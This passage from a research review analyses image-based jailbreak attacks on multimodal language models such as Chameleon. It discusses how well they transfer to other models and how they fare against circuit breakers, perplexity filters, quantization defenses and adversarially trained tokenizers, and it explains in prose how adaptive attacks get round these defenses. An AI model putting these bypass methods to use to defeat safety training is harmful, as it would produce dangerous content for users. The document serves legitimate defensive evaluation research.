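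The 0.0% on Chameleon-30B therefore counts against the simple version of the hypothesis, to the extent that it reflects one-hot images that worked on the smaller model. The hypothesis could still hold if the two models respond similarly to natural images but not to the strange token sequences that an optimizer finds. GCG strings are also strange and still transfer, but they are much shorter. So the greater freedom that Schaeffer and colleagues describe could matter even when the attack consists entirely of valid tokens.

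### How far newer attacks transfer

Later attacks are designed to keep the image from fitting one model too closely. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a model's weights by as little as 0.0002 could make an ordinary jailbreak image fail. Its method searches for images that tolerate more variation. Images made this way on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded on at most 3% of requests to GPT-5, 5% to Claude Sonnet 4 and 19% to Gemini 2.5 Pro, even with up to 100 different images per request.

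The rates on open adapter-based models were far higher, averaging about 50% for the ordinary attack that Lin and colleagues used as a baseline. This seems to contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, but much of the success may come from repeated attempts on models that refuse inconsistently. Lin and colleagues also report low rates on two "early-fusion" models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL. Both use continuous features from an image encoder, so their resistance is not evidence about tokenization.

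*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the clearest progress with an attack called UltraBreak. The attack uses one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to make a single image that is meant to work on many requests and on other models. It favors patterns that still work when the image moves or changes size, and it rewards answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. The attack also adds instructions to the text of each request, so Cui and colleagues measured how well that text works without the image. The table gives success rates on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

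| Target model | No attack | Attack text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

The image adds almost nothing on LLaVA, and on another benchmark the text alone scored slightly higher (92.1%) than the text with the image (88.3%). LLaVA's score therefore inflates the average and is little evidence of the image's effect. On the other three models, the image raises the average from about 4% to 46%, so it does transfer between models, and much more than Schaeffer and colleagues could achieve. The highest of the three rates is on a relative of the model used to make the image.

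The gains shrink on commercial models. On a set of requests that left out the most harmful ones, UltraBreak averaged 32.3% across three small or older models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, compared with 20.0% without an attack. On GPT-5 it reached 26%, compared with 24% without an attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 it did worse than no attack, 20% compared with 30%. Cui and colleagues attribute this to these models being much larger than the one they used to make the image.

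UltraBreak's images contain patterns that look like letters, and Cui and colleagues think these help because many models learn to read text in pictures. That would fit the shared-data hypothesis, since different models have to interpret writing in much the same way. Large, smooth shapes might also survive quantization better than fine noise, but Cui and colleagues don't list Chameleon as a target.

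*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent success rates, 41.9% on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, for images made on Qwen3-VL-8B. These rates reflect more than transfer between models, because the method also trains small classifiers on the target's responses to earlier jailbreak images and uses them to guide the optimization. The attacker must therefore first send the target many images and record its responses. The choice of requests probably also raises the rates. Financial advice (59.8%) and legal opinions (56.1%) were among the categories with the highest success on GPT-5.6. Cui and colleagues had dropped both topics from one of their benchmarks because models may not treat such requests as harmful, which can inflate success rates.

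## Defenses tested: circuit breakers, perplexity filters and quantization itself

The attacks described so far had to overcome only Chameleon's ordinary safety training and its tokenizer. Rando and colleagues also tested the images against two defenses developed for text: circuit breakers, which retrain the model, and perplexity filters, which reject inputs that look unnatural. Other researchers have since proposed quantization itself as a defense or tried to make image tokenizers harder to fool.

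### How circuit breakers work

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead proposed disrupting the model's internal activations while it writes a harmful answer. They reasoned that these activations do not depend on which attack elicited the answer, so the defense should work even against attacks its designers have never seen.

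Training uses two collections of text. One holds harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, and the other holds ordinary conversations. Write $r(x)$ for the original model's activations on a text $x$ and $r'(x)$ for those of the model in training. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0, \cos(r(x), r'(x))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} = \|r(x) - r'(x)\|_2 .$$

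The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first loss turns the activations on harmful text away from their old direction, and the second keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both. When the finished model starts writing a harmful answer, its later layers receive activations they can't use, and it produces a refusal or nonsense.

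On Mistral-7B, a text model, circuit breakers cut the GCG attack's success rate from 88.7% to 11.2%, while scores on standard capability tests fell by less than 1%. Zou and colleagues also tested image attacks on LLaVA-NeXT, an adapter-based model, where the defense reduced compliance with harmful requests by 84%. But they had included images in the defense's training data, and their attack could change each color value by at most 32/255 of its range. The test on Chameleon was harder because Rando and colleagues trained the defense on text alone and put no limit on how much the attack could change the image.

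### Results on Chameleon

The table gives success rates on the 80 test requests and the share of requests that the defended model refused. The universal attacks are those trained on 20 requests.

| Attack | Success, no defense | Success, circuit breakers | Refusals, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.5% | 1.3% | 81.3% |
| Direct image, one-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 0.0% | 66.2% |
| Direct image, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 3.8% | 64.6% |
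| Direct text, GCG | 63.8% | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| Universal image, one-hot shortcut | 51.3% | 1.3% | 58.8% |
| Universal image, embedding shortcut | 72.5% | 10.0% | 53.8% |
| Universal text, GCG | 46.3% | 1.3% | 38.8% |

So a defense trained only on text worked at least as well against direct image attacks as against direct text attacks. This fits the reasoning behind the defense, since the harmful answer is text however the attacker obtains it. The best image result, 10.0%, comes from the embedding shortcut. Direct images made with that shortcut had failed completely on the undefended model once the real tokenizer was restored.

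Rando and colleagues made new images and strings on the defended model, so the gradients passed through the defense. But they kept the attack's ordinary objective, which rewards only a compliant opening. This objective is poorly suited to circuit breakers, because an attack could achieve it perfectly and still fail almost every time. When Zou and colleagues forced their defended models to begin with a compliant opening, the models gave a harmful answer in only 4.9% of cases on Mistral and 3.3% on Llama-3.

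Stronger attacks have since defeated circuit breakers on text models. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reached 100% success against both released models by optimizing the input vectors directly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did so with ordinary text prompts.

Schwinn and Geisler call control over input vectors an unrealistically strong assumption for proprietary models. But the embedding shortcut gives an attacker nearly that much control on Chameleon, so the 3.8% in the table is probably well below what a determined white-box attacker could achieve. The 0.0% for one-hot images may be closer to what such an attacker could achieve. Neither paper attacked Chameleon or used images.

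Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses for language models with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defense. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority of them. The researchers argue that an evaluation can never prove that a defense is robust, and that a low success rate means little unless the evaluators tried hard to break the defense. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) likewise calls adaptive evaluation "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims".

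### Gibberish and the special-character rule

Rando and colleagues report that circuit breakers often made Chameleon unusable, with replies full of special characters. The judge models sometimes misclassified this gibberish as a successful jailbreak. The researchers therefore stopped counting a reply from the defended model as a success if it contained more than 15 special characters, excluding common marks such as commas and periods.

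Some correction was necessary, but this one can also remove real successes. A harmful answer written in computer code or with many formatting symbols could easily exceed 15. The rule also applied only to the defended model, so the drop from 71.3% to 0.0% reflects both the defense and stricter counting.

The refusal rates limit how much this could matter. With direct one-hot images, the defended model refused 53 of 80 requests and gave no replies that counted as unsafe. The other 27 replies were neither. If all 27 were harmful answers that the rule discarded, the true success rate would be 34%, still less than half the undefended rate. The actual error must be much smaller, because about 14 replies were neither unsafe nor refusals even without an attack. For direct GCG, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 62.5%, almost the undefended rate, so the text result depends far more on what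 the discarded replies contained.

A model that answers every prompt with gibberish has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. *AnchorRep* (2026) measures this problem with a "Benign Garble Rate", the share of safe prompts that get garbled replies. Rando and colleagues give no such figure, so it is unclear from their results whether a milder version of the defense would have stopped the jailbreak images and left Chameleon usable. The small capability losses on Mistral and Llama-3 suggest that a better-tuned version might exist, but Chameleon was prone to refusing harmless instructions even without circuit breakers.

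### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a sequence. For tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right) .$$

A perplexity filter calculates the perplexity of each incoming prompt and rejects those above a threshold. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. GCG strings tend to read like random fragments, and *Innocence in the Crossfire* (2025) describes them as easy to detect with a simple perplexity filter. Zou and colleagues consider such filters effective only against attackers who do not adapt to them.

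Chameleon predicts image tokens as well as words, so perplexity can also be calculated for images. Rando and colleagues compared GCG prompts with the same requests without the added string, and jailbreak images with 50 ordinary images. Direct GCG attacks raised average perplexity per token by 2.51. Average perplexity was 1.14 lower for one-hot images than for ordinary images and 1.21 lower for embedding images, with similar reductions for universal images. On average, jailbreak images would therefore score as less suspicious than ordinary ones under a filter that flags only high perplexity.

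These averages don't give a filter's detection rate, which also depends on how much perplexity varies between prompts. Suppose that perplexity follows a bell curve, that attacks shift the curve by 2.51 without changing its width, and that an operator sets the threshold to reject 5% of ordinary prompts. The filter would catch 81% of the attacks if the standard deviation were 1, but 13% if it were 5. Rando and colleagues don't report the standard deviation. GCG also doesn't always produce a large shift, since their universal string trained on ten requests raised perplexity by only 0.14.

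The result for images is firmer, because a filter that rejects high-perplexity inputs cannot work well at any threshold if the attacks score lower than ordinary inputs. An operator could also reject unusually low scores, but the paper does not test this, and an attacker who knew the rule could try to aim for the normal range.

The −1.14 for one-hot images is the more relevant number, because perplexity is computed from actual tokens, and direct images made with the embedding shortcut stop working when the real tokenizer supplies those tokens. But this number may describe failed jailbreaks, since the paper lists its perplexity figures with the results for the model with circuit breakers, on which every direct one-hot image failed. Successful jailbreaks might score differently.

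### Quantization as a deliberate defense

Rando and colleagues treated Chameleon's quantizer as an obstacle to get around. *Q-MLLM*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, adds a quantizer to adapter-based models as a defense. Its main version follows the design of LLaVA-1.5. A CLIP encoder turns the picture into 576 vectors, and the model quantizes them with a codebook of 16,000 entries. A second codebook, with 128 entries, classifies the picture as a whole, and the system refuses pictures in classes associated with content such as weapons or pornography.

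*Q-MLLM* measures the defense success rate, the share of harmful requests that do not get a harmful reply. Its model scored 100% against ImgJP, a gradient attack that seeks compliant answers, even with no limit on changes to the image, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 26.2% in that setting. The model averaged 98.4% across ImgJP, a second gradient attack and two attacks that place harmful text or pictures inside the image. Versions built on two other models also scored 100% against ImgJP. The second gradient attack succeeded on one of 40 requests, and the model answered that request even without an adversarial image.

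According to the paper, quantization works because it stops the gradient from reaching the pixels and because small changes do not move a vector into another cell. The evidence is loss curves for one harmful request. The loss kept falling on LLaVA-1.5, but on *Q-MLLM* it leveled off after about 250 steps. With larger step sizes it leveled off after about 500 steps, and with smaller ones it barely fell.

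The initial fall in the loss is hard to reconcile with a fully blocked gradient, because a zero gradient would leave the image and the loss unchanged. *Q-MLLM*'s training uses approximate gradients to get past the quantizer, and the attack code may have used them too, but the paper describes no differentiable substitute for the quantizer in its attacks. Its loss analysis varies only the step size. It cites neither Rando and colleagues nor the 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues on obfuscated gradients.

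The claim has therefore not been refuted, but it is untested against an attack built to get past the quantizer. Results on Chameleon show that a perfect defense score can be misleading. In an appendix, Rando and colleagues report that their one-hot attack, with the real tokenizer restored, succeeded 0.0% of the time at a softmax temperature of 1, 47.5% at 6 and 0.0% at 10.

*Q-MLLM* may even be easier to attack than Chameleon. It passes its codebook vectors directly to the language model, whereas Chameleon looks up separate embeddings, so an attacker could use the straight-through estimator without training a shortcut. This is an inference from the design, and images from such an attack might still fail to jailbreak the model. No later work seems to have tested *Q-MLLM* against this attack. The *Q-MLLM* paper also does not test attacks that search without gradients, and acknowledges that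 it cannot guarantee protection against them.

### Making the tokenizer harder to fool

Other tokenizers have faced attacks that approximate the gradient through the quantizer. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the changes of at most 2/255 that defeated UniTok on one small benchmark also cut its average accuracy across three from 84.1% to 0.0%. They then retrained the tokenizer's encoder on adversarial images. If $h_i^{\theta}$ is the retrained encoder's vector at position $i$ and $h_i$ the original's, training minimizes

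$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_i \big\| h_i^{\theta}(x+\delta) - h_i(x) \big\|_2^2$$

averaged over many images $x$. At each training step, an attack looks for the small change $\delta$ that moves the vectors furthest, and the encoder learns to bring them back. The codebook and everything after it stay the same. Training with changes of up to 8/255 restored accuracy under the 2/255 attack to 65.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 84.1% to 77.8%. Attacks twice as large reduced the retrained model's accuracy to 50.1%.

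The retrained tokenizer also protected a multimodal language model in a few captioning examples. Altered photographs made the model output captions the attacker chose when it used the original tokenizer, including a request to transfer money to a bank account. The model still described the photographs correctly when it used the retrained one. But the training covers only small changes to natural pictures, so it may not protect against unrestricted images like those used on Chameleon.

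Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) had less success with similar defenses in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*. They tested four tokenizers on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. In one setup, a decoder turns the tokens back into an image and a classifier then makes a diagnosis. The measure is AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the classifier ranks every pair the wrong way round.

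Three defenses, which retrained the encoder, the decoder or both, had AUCs between 0.858 and 0.996 against attacks that ignored the defense. An adaptive attack with a straight-through gradient reduced the AUCs to about 0 on three of the four tokenizers. On the fourth, which rounds numbers to fixed levels instead of using a learned codebook, the AUCs were between 0.014 and 0.781 for two of the three kinds of image. Each figure comes from only 128 images, but sampling error cannot explain a fall from above 0.85 to about 0.

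The encoder defense was adapted from the method of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, whose own version kept much of its accuracy under a straight-through attack. The difference is most likely due to training. Bhagwatkar and colleagues computed fresh attacks throughout training on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, while Loughzali and colleagues used 128 images and attacks they had computed in advance. Nasr and colleagues similarly report that training against a fixed set of attacks fails quickly, and that only attacks optimized during training have produced meaningful robustness, limited to the kinds of attack used. The two studies also differ in training objectives and in how they used the tokens, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

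Neither study measured jailbreak success on a safety-trained chat model. Bhagwatkar and colleagues made a model produce unsafe captions but did not test whether images could overcome a refusal, and Loughzali and colleagues asked medical questions. Fooling a classifier is also easier than jailbreaking a model, because any wrong label counts, while a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of answer. The drop to 0.0% on UniTok therefore doesn't predict how often a jailbreak image would work on a chat model that uses it.

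Both studies bear on *Q-MLLM*'s claim that small changes leave tokens unchanged. On the tokenizers they tested, quantization did little to keep tokens stable. In a test of a medical tokenizer with a single learned codebook, changes of at most 0.4% of the brightness range altered between 85% and 98% of the tokens. The number of altered tokens was also a poor guide to whether an attack had worked. On LLaVA-Med, a medical question-answering model, two attacks each changed nearly all the tokens, but one left 98% of the answers correct and the other only 1%. The harmful attack had pushed the encoder's vectors about twice as far. Bhagwatkar and colleagues similarly found that even failed attacks on one family of models changed about 125 of 128 tokens.
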